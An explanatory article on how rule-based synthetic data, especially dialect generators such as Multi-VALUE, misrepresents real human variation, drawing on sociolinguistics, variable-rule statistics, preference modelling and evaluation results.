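# When rule-generated synthetic data misrepresents real human variation

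## Rules, synthetic data and the kinds of human variation

Synthetic data is artificial data that stands in for records of real people or events. Researchers use it to train and test machine-learning systems when they cannot get enough real data, cannot afford it or may not share it. Much of it now comes from large language models and other programs that learn patterns from examples. Rule-generated data comes from an older method, in which people write the patterns by hand as explicit instructions, such as "drop the verb 'is' here with probability 0.6". People have written such rules to imitate dialects, typing errors, medical histories and judgments of which of two answers is better. Real people differ from one another and vary from day to day, but a set of rules includes only the differences that its writer thought of and could quantify.

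Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, sort synthetic data by how much it depends on collected data and how much on assumptions about the world. Patient records with random noise added to the ages depend mostly on collected data. Simulated data depends almost entirely on what its makers believe to be true, which works very well when those beliefs are secure, as with the rules of Go. Their hard case is a set of invented résumés for women who would do well at Amazon, where an experimental hiring program had learned from past résumés to rate women lower. Whoever invents those résumés must already know what successful women's careers look like. Rules about human behaviour are usually more like the assumptions behind these résumés than like the rules of Go.

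### A generator with three rules

Three rules can rewrite the sentence "She is smart, she speaks English and she didn't want any help". Each rule covers one feature, a describable trait of a way of speaking, and has a firing rate, the share of suitable places where the program applies the rule.

| Rule | Before | After | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop "is" before an adjective | She is smart | She smart | 0.6 |
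| Drop the -s of the verb | she speaks English | she speak English | 0.3 |
| Double the negation | didn't want any help | didn't want no help | 0.6 |

The program finds one place where each rule could apply and draws a random number there to decide whether to apply it. Eight outputs are possible. The most likely, at 25% (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6), is "She smart, she speaks English and she didn't want no help". All three rules fire in about 11% of runs, and in another 11% none does and the sentence is unchanged. The generator's feature inventory, the full list of forms that its rules can produce, contains only the three new forms, however many times the program runs.

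The features are real. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) uses rules for these and 186 others to imitate 50 dialects of English, and 0.6 and 0.3 are two of its firing rates.

### Why people write rules

Cost is the obvious reason. A collection of real dialect needs speakers, recordings and people to annotate them, while a finished set of rules turns out sentences for almost nothing. The labels also survive the change. Suppose a reading test pairs the sentence above with the question "Did she want any help?" and the answer "no". The answer is still "no" after all three rules have fired, so an old labelled dataset becomes a dialect dataset without new annotation. Ziems and colleagues designed their rules to alter grammar and keep meaning for exactly this purpose. (Models trained on standard English did sometimes flip from "yes" to "no", or the reverse, when they met a doubled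 negation. The label was right and the model was wrong, which is what such a test is for.)

Privacy matters most in medicine. Synthea, a widely used generator of patient records, follows rules that describe the course of an imaginary patient's life. Because such rules contain only statistics, they are usually not subject to special data-protection requirements, according to *Automatic Extraction of Rules for Generating Synthetic Patient Data* (2025). The same paper notes that writing good rules takes expert knowledge and realistic sample data, so someone still has to look at real patient data. When a method uses any real records, *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, stresses the need to ask whether the output could reveal private information.

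Licences can be as much of an obstacle as privacy. Han (2026) worked on Korean in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, using a language for which recorded dialect conversations from five regions already exist. The provider lets researchers publish models trained on the recordings, but not the data itself or anything that merely extracts or converts it. Generating sentences by rule only partly avoided this restriction. Han withheld the synthetic training sets too, because a reader could recover the licensed pairings of dialect and standard words from them.

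### Between groups, between people, within one person

The toy generator describes one group of speakers. A second group would need a second column of firing rates, and the differences between the columns would represent variation between groups. *Multi-VALUE* likewise uses a set of rates for each dialect.

People within a group also differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a dialect's speakers drop "is" in 90% of the places where the dialect allows it, and the other half in 30%. A firing rate of 0.6 matches the group's average but no individual speaker's rate. If the program used that rate to write 100 sentences where "is" could be dropped for each of a thousand imaginary speakers, nearly all of them would drop it between 50 and 70 times, and practically none would come near 30 or 90.

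One person's speech also varies across situations. The same speaker may drop "is" freely among friends and hardly ever in a job interview. Linguists call the style that suits a situation a register, and they find regular statistical patterns when they count such choices. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of their own system, that a dialect is less a fixed pattern than a range of options that speakers switch on and off, and use more or less often, depending on the company. A rule with a single firing rate cannot reproduce this variation.

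*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) gives some figures for the size of these differences, though for survey answers and not for speech. About 2,000 people answered some of the same survey questions twice, typically four weeks apart, and the paper measures how far each answer lay from the average answer to that question. Of the variance in those distances, 61.2% was stable across the two occasions and 38.8% was not. The unstable part does not measure register, since people saw the same questionnaire both times, but it suggests that a single answer is an unreliable record of the person who gave it.

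Of the 61.2 stable points, only 6.4 came from some people giving higher answers than others overall. The other 54.8 came from particular people's leanings on particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. If speech varies in a similar way, a generator cannot capture individuals by giving each one a single setting for how strongly they use dialect. Ahn and colleagues also show that this problem is easy to miss, because shuffling a set of simulated answers among the respondents leaves the average and spread for each question unchanged, even though every answer may now belong to the wrong person.

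### Which behaviours, how often, and which together

A generator can lack a behaviour altogether. The toy generator cannot produce "ain't" at any firing rate. Han found that even with the probability of every change raised to 1.0, the synthetic Korean was less dialectal than real dialectal Korean, because the list of forms was too short. *Multi-VALUE* has a much longer list, but it includes only features that linguists met often enough to record, in the form they recorded, and it largely omits vocabulary.

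A generator can also produce the right behaviours at the wrong frequency. This is probably the easiest error to fix, as long as someone has a sample of real speech to count them in.

Errors in which features occur together are harder to see. Suppose the invented speakers who drop "is" 90% of the time also double their negations 90% of the time, while the rest do each 30% of the time. The toy generator gets both overall rates right, at 60%, but it draws a separate random number for each rule, so its sentences combine the features in the wrong proportions.

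| In sentences with a place for both features | Real speakers | Toy generator |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 45% | 36% |
| Only one of them | 30% | 48% |
| Neither | 25% | 16% |

The generator produces far too many half-and-half sentences because its rules leave out the variation between people. In the real group, one feature is evidence about who is speaking, and therefore about what else that person will say. Checking the features one at a time would not reveal the problem.

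Simulated people that run on language models show a related fault. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests, they matched the established direction of psychological effects 84.3% of the time. But they failed to reproduce how strongly one person's states are related to each other, and the error was consistently in the same direction.

### Training on synthetic data and testing on it

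Developers use synthetic data to train systems, test them, or both, and the same error has different consequences in each use. In training, some errors do no harm. A system that has learned to understand a sentence with or without "is" will probably do as well whether the rule fired at a rate of 0.6 or 0.4. A form missing from the data is more serious, because the system is never trained on it. In either case, a later trial with real people can reveal any damage.

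When synthetic data is used for testing, its errors directly affect the score, and they go uncorrected unless someone repeats the test with real people, as Ziems and colleagues did. A version of the language model BERT, trained to answer questions in standard English, scored 77.2 out of 100 on standard questions and 70.8 on questions that the rules had turned into Indian English. On questions that speakers of Indian English had checked and corrected, it scored 72.3. The rule-made test therefore modestly overestimated the loss, at 6.4 points when it was nearer 4.9, probably because the rules inserted dialect features more often than some speakers would use them.

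A test that shares its rules with the training data overstates how well a model performs. Han found that a score built from the same list of forms as the training sentences ranked a model trained on rule-generated data above one trained on real speech, but this advantage disappeared in a comparison with sentences from human speakers. The legal scholars Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey, whose work Cofone and colleagues discuss, suggest that synthetic data might be suitable for training but not for testing when a decision has to be explainable.

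Roboticists encountered this problem early in simulators, which are programs that stand in for an environment or a person. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, Brooks (1992) wrote that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. A few years later, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved control programs for a small two-wheeled robot. In a simulation without noise, one program scored well by turning exactly ninety degrees each time and circling the room indefinitely. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it ran into things.

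The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how well a system does in simulation and how well it does in the real world or with real people. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) call this the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments. The distinction is useful because a robust system can do well despite a poor simulator, and roboticists often train for robustness by varying the simulator at random (domain randomization). The people in their simulators are still mostly simplified figures with preset movements and basic reactions, and a control program can come to exploit those simplifications.

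### Preference pairs and reward models

Rules can also imitate human judgment, and here the data looks different. To train a chatbot to give answers that people like, developers collect preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one. They train a reward model on the pairs, so that it gives each response a score, and then adjust the chatbot towards responses that score highly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, set out in this form, with $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the rewards of responses A and B:

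$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. If A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2, the difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and the probability that A is chosen is 1/1.37, or 73%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 103 and 102 would give the same probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. In training, developers adjust the reward model to make the labels they collected as probable as possible. If people chose A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting difference is about 1.

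*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists call the formula a binary logit. It assumes that every response has one underlying strength and that people's choices are "a noisy reflection" of it, in the words of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). But A could receive 73 choices out of 100 because each of 100 people wavers and leans towards A, or because 73 people would choose A every time and 27 would choose B every time. The reward model ends up with a difference of 1 in both cases, and in the second case a chatbot that always gives A will always disappoint the same 27 people.

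*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and cultural context, on which two reasonable annotators may differ. For this reason, Singh and colleagues object to pooling different people's labels and want a model that adapts to each user. Training one takes many labelled pairs sorted by person, which are slow and difficult to collect, so they had language models produce more than a million synthetic pairs. Preference labels from a language model are called AI feedback. A simpler substitute is a scripted teacher, a program that labels pairs by a fixed formula, such as "prefer the correct answer, and of two correct answers the shorter". Whoever writes the formula must decide which reasons count, how much weight each gets and how they combine, much as whoever writes a dialect generator must choose the forms,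 how often each rule fires and whether the rules fire independently.

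## How variation in speech is patterned

Linguists long looked for order in language by setting variation aside. Hermann Paul, whose 1880 theory influenced generations of linguists, held that only an individual's speech has real structure and that a community's usage is a kind of average. In *Empirical Foundations for a Theory of Language Change* (1968), Weinreich, Labov and Herzog objected that such an average is often meaningless. For example, some people call a fizzy drink "soda" and others call it "pop", and the two words have no average.

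Weinreich and colleagues proposed instead that a language has "orderly heterogeneity". Its speakers alternate between forms, and how often they choose each one depends on the surrounding words, the speaker and the situation, in ways that a researcher can measure. Speakers can alternate even within a sentence, as in this example of a kind that Weinreich and colleagues often heard from Black children at play in Northern US cities: "Make believe this is a team and this a team!" The child uses "is" in the first half and drops it in the second. This counts against the view that dialect speakers always use the dialect form and that each exception is a brief switch into the standard language, because a change of dialect between the two halves is hard to believe.

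If variation were free, the choice between forms would be random. To rule that out, they asked for figures showing that a form becomes more or less common as something else changes. Without that requirement, a grammar would fill up with rules that apply "sometimes". A rule that applies at a rate of 0.6 in every context is still a rule of this kind, because its rate doesn't vary with anything else.

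### Three department stores

William Labov had already collected such figures. *The Social Stratification of (r) in New York City Department Stores* (Labov, 1972) describes how he walked through three Manhattan stores in November 1962 and asked the staff for a department he knew was on the fourth floor. When they answered "Fourth floor", he leaned forward and said "Excuse me?", and they usually repeated it with more emphasis. This gave each person up to four chances to pronounce an *r* that New Yorkers often dropped. He then stepped out of sight and wrote down what he heard. He did this with 264 people in about six and a half hours, and none of them knew anyone was studying their speech.

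At Saks Fifth Avenue, the most expensive store, 62% of the staff pronounced at least one *r*, compared with 51% at Macy's and 20% at S. Klein, the cheapest. The same order appeared when Labov counted only white saleswomen from New York. Even within Saks, the share was 74% on the spacious upper floors and 46% on the crowded ground floor. Pronunciation also varied by word. Across the stores, people pronounced the *r* 23% of the time in their first "fourth" and 39% of the time in their first "floor". When they repeated the words, the rate rose to 48% for "floor" but barely changed for "fourth".

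Labov admits that he may have resolved some doubtful cases in favour of his hypothesis, because he made his notes from memory and knew what he expected to hear. But his tape-recorded interviews on the Lower East Side showed the same unusual pattern by age and status. In *Saks vs. Macys*, Guy follows the pronunciation through repeats of the store study in 1986 and 2009.

In Labov's counts, more people at Saks pronounced every *r* than would be expected from the store's average rates. The rates at the four positions were 30%, 63%, 40% and 64%. If everyone there had followed those rates and each *r* had been independent of the others, about 5% of people would have pronounced all four. Among those who gave a complete answer, 24% did.

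| Store | All four, observed | All four, expected | None, observed | None, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saks | 24% | 5% | 30% | 6% |
| Macy's | 22% | 2% | 41% | 12% |
| S. Klein | 6% | under 0.1% | 82% | 63% |

The groups are small, with 33 to 48 people per store, but more than half of the Saks staff were consistent all four times, compared with about one in ten predicted from the average rates.

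### Where "is" can disappear

Some parts of the pattern hardly vary. For *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula*, Labov (1969) and his colleagues spent long periods with six groups of boys and teenagers in Harlem. They recorded the friends talking together, each with his own microphone, because people tend to answer questions about their dialect in terms of the standard language.

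The speakers of African American English in these recordings often left out "is" and "are" before a noun, an adjective, a place or a verb in *-ing*, as in "He fast in everything he do". But they kept the verb under emphasis and at the end of a clause, as in "That's what he is: a brother". They also kept the "'m" in "I'm" in well over 99% of cases, and they kept "was", as well as "be" in sentences like "You got to be good". According to Rickford (1991), in *Rappin on the Copula Coffin*, virtually all researchers on the question agree that speakers keep "was" and this "be".

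Labov concluded that the dialect has the verb and that its speakers drop it only in particular places. Standard English limits contraction in a similar way, since nobody shortens "That's what he is" to "That's what he's". A rule's firing rate is therefore meaningful only once its writer has worked out where the form can vary. A program that deleted 60% of all instances of "is" would soon produce "That's what he", which is not a sentence in either dialect.

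### The variable rule

Linguists needed a way to combine all these influences into one prediction. Labov's early method added up percentages, and the total could come out above 100% or below zero. Cedergren and Sankoff (1974), in *Variable Rules*, turned the idea into a proper probability model, in which the chance that a speaker applies an optional rule depends on the surrounding words and, where needed, on the speaker and the situation. They suggested two formulas. A third, the logistic one, soon replaced both, and Sankoff and Labov (1979), in *On the Uses of Variable Rules*, give it in this form:

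$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_a + \beta_b + \dots + \beta_n$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a speaker uses the form, and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds. The term $\beta_0$ is the overall tendency, and each other term is the effect of one circumstance, such as a following vowel, a particular speaker or a formal setting. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same logistic curve for choices between two responses, with rewards in place of circumstances.

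Two speakers, one from each half of the invented dialect group, drop "is" among friends at rates of 90% and 30%. If a job interview subtracts 2 from the right-hand side, the first speaker goes from 2.2 to 0.2, a rate of 55%, and the second goes from −0.85 to −2.85, a rate of about 5%. The same effect lowers the first speaker's rate by 35 percentage points and the second's by 25, and neither rate can go below zero.

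Figures on final *t* and *d* show why the logarithm of the odds is a useful scale. English speakers often drop the last sound of "mist", but less often that of "missed", where it marks the past tense. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare collect the rates from three studies:

| Variety | "missed" | "kept" | "mist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia English | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| Chicano English | 26% | 41% | 58% |
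| Tejano English | 24% | 34% | 56% |

The overall rates differ a good deal, but in every row the order of the three words is the same and the odds of dropping the sound are three to four times as high in "mist" as in "missed". Someone writing rules for a fourth variety might reasonably borrow the order but would have to measure the rate.

The formula assumes that the effects add together. Cedergren and Sankoff found that they tend to, while Sankoff and Labov treat this as an assumption to test each time, because its failures are informative. In one case, Pascale Rousseau wrote a program that grouped speakers by their usage alone, with no data on their backgrounds. In Montreal French, it found two groups that differed in how they chose between *ce que* and *qu'est-ce que*, two ways of saying "what". One group, largely middle-class, used *qu'est-ce que* sparingly and favoured it in indirect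 questions. The other used it far more and favoured it in a different construction. A single set of effects for the whole city would have described neither group well.

### Style and identity

Linguists call a speaker's movement between registers style-shifting. In the Lower East Side interviews, Labov compared casual talk with careful talk, reading aloud and, at the most formal end, pairs of words such as "god" and "guard", which the *r* distinguishes. Speakers of all classes pronounced *r* more often as they paid more attention to their speech. The lower middle class shifted most, and in the most formal styles it pronounced *r* more often than the upper middle class did. Labov attributed this to insecurity about a pronunciation that had only recently gained prestige.

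An additive formula cannot reproduce that crossing. If formality adds the same amount for everyone, the class that pronounces more *r* in casual talk must also do so when reading a list. The model needs an extra term for the combination of class and style. A generator with one set of rates for classes and one adjustment for formality would get the lower middle class's rates wrong in the most formal styles, where its speakers try hardest.

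Later work questions whether attention to speech explains enough. Sociolinguists such as Penelope Eckert argue that speakers use variants to signal who they are, or who they would like to be at that moment. Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, give the example of "workin'", which can make an American speaker sound Southern or less intelligent. Likewise, "c u tonite" and "see you tonight" make the same appointment but may leave different impressions of the writer. (Their own experiment compares the impressions that people and language models form of such spellings.)

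Linguists still know rather little about the social meaning of grammatical forms. Childs (2025), in *Sociosyntax and the weight of the linguistic within sociolinguistics*, points out that a form's social meaning is not the same as the list of groups that use it most. So a table of rates by age, class and region could be accurate and still not explain why someone says "workin'" to one customer and "working" to the next. That choice depends on the listener, and a program that converts isolated sentences has no information about the listener.

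### Twenty chances

People with similar backgrounds can also differ widely in how often they use a form. In *Each p[ɚ]son does it th[ɛː] way*, Blaxter, Beeching and colleagues counted how often 30 people in Bristol pronounced the *r* in words like "north" and "nurse". The traditional local accent has this *r*, unlike standard southern British English. Individual rates ranged from almost zero to over 95%. Age explained part of this variation, but some speakers born before 1950 were below 30% and some born after 2000 were above 70%.

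A single firing rate erases differences like these, and a simplified population shows how much variation is lost. Each speaker has 20 chances to use a form. Half of the speakers use it 90% of the time and average 18 uses, while the other half use it 10% of the time and average 2. The mean over everyone is 10, the same as for a generator with a fixed rate of 50%.

The spread is another matter. Let $n$ be the number of chances, $p$ a speaker's own rate and $X$ that speaker's count. The variance of the counts has two parts:

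$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = n\,E[p(1-p)] + n^2\operatorname{Var}(p)$$

The term before the plus sign is the variation within speakers, which arises by chance even when a speaker's rate is constant. For these speakers it is 20 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8. The second term is the variation between speakers. Every speaker's rate is 0.4 from the average of 0.5, so this term is 400 × 0.16 = 64. For the generator, the within-speaker term is 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5, and the between-speaker term is zero.

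| | Real speakers | Generator at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean count | 10 | 10 |
| Variance within speakers | 1.8 | 5 |
| Variance between speakers | 64 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| Speakers with 6 to 14 uses | 1% | 96% |

Almost none of the generated speakers resembles a real one. The generator removed the differences between people, which made up 97% of the variance, and made each generated speaker less consistent than a real one.

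More data from the same generator would make the mismatch worse. With 200 chances each, the standard deviations would be about 80 and 7. With one chance each, the standard deviations would be identical, since both populations would use the form half the time and a speaker's habit cannot be seen in one sentence. Someone who checks generated sentences one by one will not find the fault, however many they check.

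### Features that come together

The same habits link one feature to another. In the strictest cases, two forms require each other. Weinreich and colleagues note that a Jamaican might say "im tired a tired" in Creole or "he's tired, that's all" in standard English, but not "he's tired a tired". More often, the link is a matter of degree. In New York, the researchers could estimate how far back in the mouth speakers pronounced the vowel in "father" from how they pronounced the vowels in "bad" and "lost".

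An implicational scale ranks features so that anyone who uses a rarer one also uses all the more common ones, but not necessarily the reverse. David DeCamp proposed such a scale for Jamaican speech in 1971. If doubled negation is the most common of the toy generator's three features, followed by dropping "is" and then dropping the verb's *-s*, a speaker who says "she speak English" will also drop "is" and double negations, though not every time. Only four of the eight possible combinations of features can then occur in a speaker's repertoire. With ten features, the scale allows 11 combinations out of 1,024. Real scales have exceptions, but a program that applies each feature separately does not follow a scale.

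To see how much of the link between features a generator loses, we can add a second feature for the speakers with 20 chances. They also have 20 chances to use this feature, and each person uses both features at the same rate, either 90% or 10%. The two counts then have a correlation of 64/65.8, or 0.97, across speakers.

| Rates | Standard deviation of each count | Correlation of the two counts |
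|---|---|---|
| Real speakers: one personal rate for both features | 8.1 | 0.97 |
| Generator: 50% for everyone | 2.2 | 0 |
| Generator: a separate personal rate for each feature | 8.1 | 0 |

Multi-VALUE gives all speakers of a dialect the same rates. The last row shows a problem with repairing such a generator by drawing a separate rate for each speaker and feature. This restores the right spread, but half of the generated speakers use one feature constantly and the other hardly ever, which nobody in the real population does.

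### When an average is enough

Labov wrote in 2014 that "the individual does not exist as a unit of linguistic analysis", and he had evidence that speakers in a community share a system. Sankoff and Labov cite Gregory Guy's work on final *t* and *d*, which compared 14 influences across speakers. Every speaker showed the expected order wherever Guy had more than 30 examples in each setting. One Philadelphian recorded for a whole day closely matched 19 others recorded for an hour or two.

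However, the influences work in the same direction for these speakers. A memoir of Labov from the National Academy of Sciences (2025) likewise notes that people may differ in how often they use a form and still respond to the same constraints. Even the shared directions may result partly from averaging. Blaxter and colleagues point out that an influence that works in opposite directions for different speakers tends to cancel out in pooled data and disappear from the results.

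Still, an average is enough for some purposes, such as estimating how often a form will appear in a million sentences. It can also be enough for training or testing a system that handles each sentence separately, because when each speaker has only one chance to use the form, data generated at a fixed rate looks the same as data from the real population.

In *Variation is the Norm*, Lutgen, Plum and colleagues (2026) argue that language technology wrongly treats variation as noise to clean away. They test this on Luxembourgish, which has an official spelling that schools hardly teach. Their program replaced standard spellings with variants from the records of a popular online spellchecker, choosing each variant in proportion to how often users had typed it, but it had no way to give a writer consistent habits. It altered between 64% and 83% of the words, depending on the dataset.

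Adding altered text to the training data still helped. A model that learned to classify requests from standard text alone scored 58.0 on standard test sentences and 46.5 on altered ones. Training on both versions raised the scores to 68.6 and 65.8. Some of that gain may be due to the combined set having twice as many examples, and the same program produced the altered sentences for both training and testing. On comments by real readers, the choice of training data made almost no difference, with scores between 64.0 and 64.5. But in that case the researchers had made the standard version with a correction program that changed only about 29% of the words, so the training sets were much more alike.

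Averages are not enough when a system deals with the same person repeatedly, or when it matters which people its mistakes affect. If a voice assistant misunderstands the form from the 20-chances example one time in five, the average real user and the average generated user both encounter two errors over 20 chances. But the real users who use the form often average 3.6 errors, and the others average 0.4. A developer who tested the assistant on speakers generated at a fixed 50% would expect about two errors for everybody, and would have no reason to suspect that half of the real users encounter nine times as many errors as the other half.

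## How a rule-based dialect generator works

Multi-VALUE takes its features and their firing rates from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), a public database of 235 grammatical features. Linguists compiled it from published studies and interviews with speakers, and rated how widespread each feature is in each variety of English. Ziems and colleagues turned every rating into a fixed rate:

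| Rating in eWAVE | Firing rate |
|---|---|
| Pervasive or obligatory | 100% |
| Neither pervasive nor extremely rare | 60% |
| Exists, but extremely rare | 30% |
| Absent, or no information | 0% |

These rates are rough. The program applies an extremely rare feature in 30% of the places where it could occur and a pervasive one every time. But even people who use a feature constantly don't always use it, like the child who kept the first "is" and dropped the second in "this is a team and this a team". And because a rating describes a whole community, "extremely rare" could mean that everybody uses a form very occasionally or that one village uses it all the time. The program applies the same 30% rate to everybody in both cases. Unlike the probability in a variable rule, the rate also stays the same regardless of the occasion and the surrounding words, as long as the grammar allows the change.

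In the abstract of the paper's first version, Ziems and colleagues called the resulting density of features an upper bound on the natural density, though the abstract on their project page omits the phrase. The claim is almost certainly true for rare features. It is less obvious for middle-grade features, which the generator applies 60% of the time, because a real speaker could use one 90% of the time.

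An earlier system from the same group, VALUE, had rules for 11 features of African American English. Multi-VALUE's 189 rules cover at least 80% of the features that eWAVE lists for each dialect. Most of the missing features depend on information that a standard sentence doesn't contain. For example, some varieties have different pronouns for groups of two, three, and four or more people, but "They left early" doesn't show how many people left. Ziems and colleagues also excluded creoles, because creoles have their own vocabularies and speakers of other Englishes can't easily understand them.

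### One rule on one sentence

Some rules swap a single word, while others, such as the "give passive" rule, rebuild the sentence. In a passive sentence such as "John was scolded by his boss", the subject receives the action. Speakers of Colloquial Singapore English can form such sentences with "give". According to eWAVE, this construction is pervasive in Singapore, rare in Philippine English and in the English of the island of Tristan da Cunha, and absent everywhere else. The rule's firing rate is therefore 100% in one dialect, 30% in two and zero in the other 47.

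The program first runs the sentence through spaCy, a free parser, which labels each word's part of speech and its grammatical role. The rule then works from those labels:

| Words | Role | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| John | subject of a passive verb | keeps it at the front and puts "give" after it |
| was | passive auxiliary | drops it |
| scolded | main verb, a past participle | moves it to the end as "scold" |
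| by | introduces whoever did it | drops it |
| his boss | the one who did it | puts it after "give" |

The rule turns "John was scolded by his boss" into "John give his boss scold". It applies only if the parser finds a past participle as the main verb, a passive subject and a phrase for whoever did the action. It leaves "John was scolded" unchanged because that sentence doesn't mention who scolded him.

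Parsing lets the rules make distinctions that search-and-replace cannot. The word "her" is an object in "give it to her" (compare "him") and a possessive in "her cart" (compare "his"), and a rule that changes only possessives has to tell them apart. But a parsing error can make a rule produce the wrong sentence. If the parser labeled "noon" as the one who did the scolding in "John was scolded by noon", the program would write "John give noon scold".

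After one rule, the program goes on to the next. Chicano English has 30 rules and Urban African American English has 118.

### What the speakers checked

To check whether the output sounded right, Ziems and colleagues hired 72 speakers of ten dialects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and used a survey to screen them by dialect. These annotators reviewed about 19,000 pairs of sentences, each made up of a standard English sentence and the program's altered version of it. They said whether the words and word order of the altered sentence "look like something you could say" and, if not, which of the highlighted changes were wrong. Three annotators judged each pair, and the result was decided by majority vote.

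The paper gives scores for 92 rules, each tested on at least five different sentences. Every rule was right more than 81% of the time, 74 were right more than 95% of the time, and 55 were never wrong. That is a good result for rules that programmers wrote largely from descriptions in an atlas.

The other 97 rules have no score. They include "give passive" and the toy generator's first rule, which turns "She is smart" into "She smart". The toy generator's other two rules scored 94.9% (dropping the verb's *-s*) and 92.9% (doubling the negation).

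The scores also apply to rules rather than dialects. Of the 72 annotators, 53 spoke Chicano, colloquial American or Indian English. Urban African American English and Black South African English had one annotator each, so three speakers of either dialect cannot have voted on the same sentence. Forty of the 50 dialects had no annotators. Singapore English is one of them, yet 52 of its 67 rules count as validated because speakers of other dialects accepted them.

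Participants didn't have to say how often or with whom they would use a form, so someone who says "ain't" twice a year and someone who says it in every other sentence would both answer yes. The check therefore tested part of the feature inventory but not the firing rates. It also couldn't show whether the people who use one feature also use another.

Speakers of a dialect may disagree even about what people could say in it. Artemova, Blaschke and Plank (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties*, wrote 18 rules that turn standard German into colloquial German. German has no counterpart to eWAVE, so they chose the features from more than thirty works of linguistics. Two native speakers scored 200 altered sentences for naturalness, from 1 to 5, and gave the same score only 54% of the time. One rule reverses two verbs at the end of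 a clause, so that "kommen will" ("wants to come") becomes "will kommen". Its sentences averaged 5 from one speaker and 1 from the other.

The reversed order is normal in only a few regions. The generous annotator came from elsewhere but had read about the construction, while the other had never seen it before the task. Artemova and colleagues reasonably kept the rule on the grounds that such judgments are subjective. A majority vote, like those used for Multi-VALUE's scores, would have converted this regional difference into an accuracy score.

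### From single rules to whole questions

Multi-VALUE's main test case is CoQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions asked in sequence, as in a conversation. The rules changed 1,726 of its 7,983 questions for Chicano English and 6,825 for Indian English. Speakers of the two dialects then judged each changed question as a whole, and found 82.7% of the Chicano English questions acceptable but only 66.1% of the Indian English ones.

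Individual rules scored far better than that, and part of the reason is arithmetic. If each change is right with probability $a$, a question contains $k$ changes and the errors are independent, the whole question is right with probability $a^k$. With $a$ at 95%:

| Changes in the question | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 8 | 66% |

Indian English has three times as many rules as Chicano English, so its questions have more changes and more errors. Still, eight changes would be a lot for the short questions in CoQA. The rules probably also do worse in some sentences than their average scores suggest, and interfere with each other. In a sample from the annotators' screen, "What was it called?" becomes "What-all have been it called?" Two rules that each scored above 99% seem to have made these changes, one for "what-all" and one that replaces the simple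 past with the perfect.

Rule-based generators distort longer texts more. *Should LLMs, like, Generate How Users Talk?* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) includes a paragraph of travel advice that was run through Multi-VALUE. The program removed all fourteen prepositions, leaving phrases such as "Look places full parking lots". Dropping a preposition is a real dialect feature, and the rule for it had scored 99.7% on sentences like "I'm going town". A rule that applied to each preposition independently 60% of the time would delete all fourteen less than once in a thousand runs, so either the rate was 100% or the program decided once for the whole paragraph. Oh and colleagues were promoting a rival system and had no reason to pick an example that made Multi-VALUE look good, but a rule that works like this cannot reproduce the speech of anyone who drops some prepositions and keeps others.

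### Scores before and after correction

The speakers who reviewed the CoQA questions could also rewrite or undo whatever sounded wrong. These corrections produced the test on which BERT lost slightly less than on raw rule output. Ziems and colleagues also used it to compare three versions of RoBERTa, a related language model, each with different training questions. On standard questions, the version trained on standard English scored 81.8 out of 100. On Indian English the scores were:

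| Training questions | Raw rule output | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 76.1 | 77.7 |
| A mixture of rule-made dialects | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Rule-made Indian English | 80.3 | 80.5 |

The three models rank in the same order in both columns, so a developer who used the raw test to choose between them would have chosen correctly. As with BERT, most of the standard model's loss (4.1 of the original 5.7 points) remained after correction.

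The raw test was less accurate for measuring improvement. It showed a benefit of 4.2 points from training on Indian English, compared with 2.8 on the corrected test.

The standard model scored 81.5 on the raw Chicano English questions and 81.6 on the corrected ones, barely below its score on standard English. Ziems and colleagues count this as a match, but there was little difference to predict. The rules had left 78% of the questions unchanged, and the speakers approved most of the rest. If the accuracy figures mean what they appear to mean, about 96% of the Chicano English questions are identical, word for word, in the two tests, compared with about 71% for Indian English.

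The corrected questions also began as rule output. Annotators fixed errors in the program's sentences rather than asking questions in their own words. If they had written their own questions, they might have chosen another verb, used a feature that has no rule, or written plain standard English. The corrected set includes these choices only where an annotator happened to introduce them during a repair. It is better evidence than the raw output, but questions that speakers wrote from scratch would be better still.

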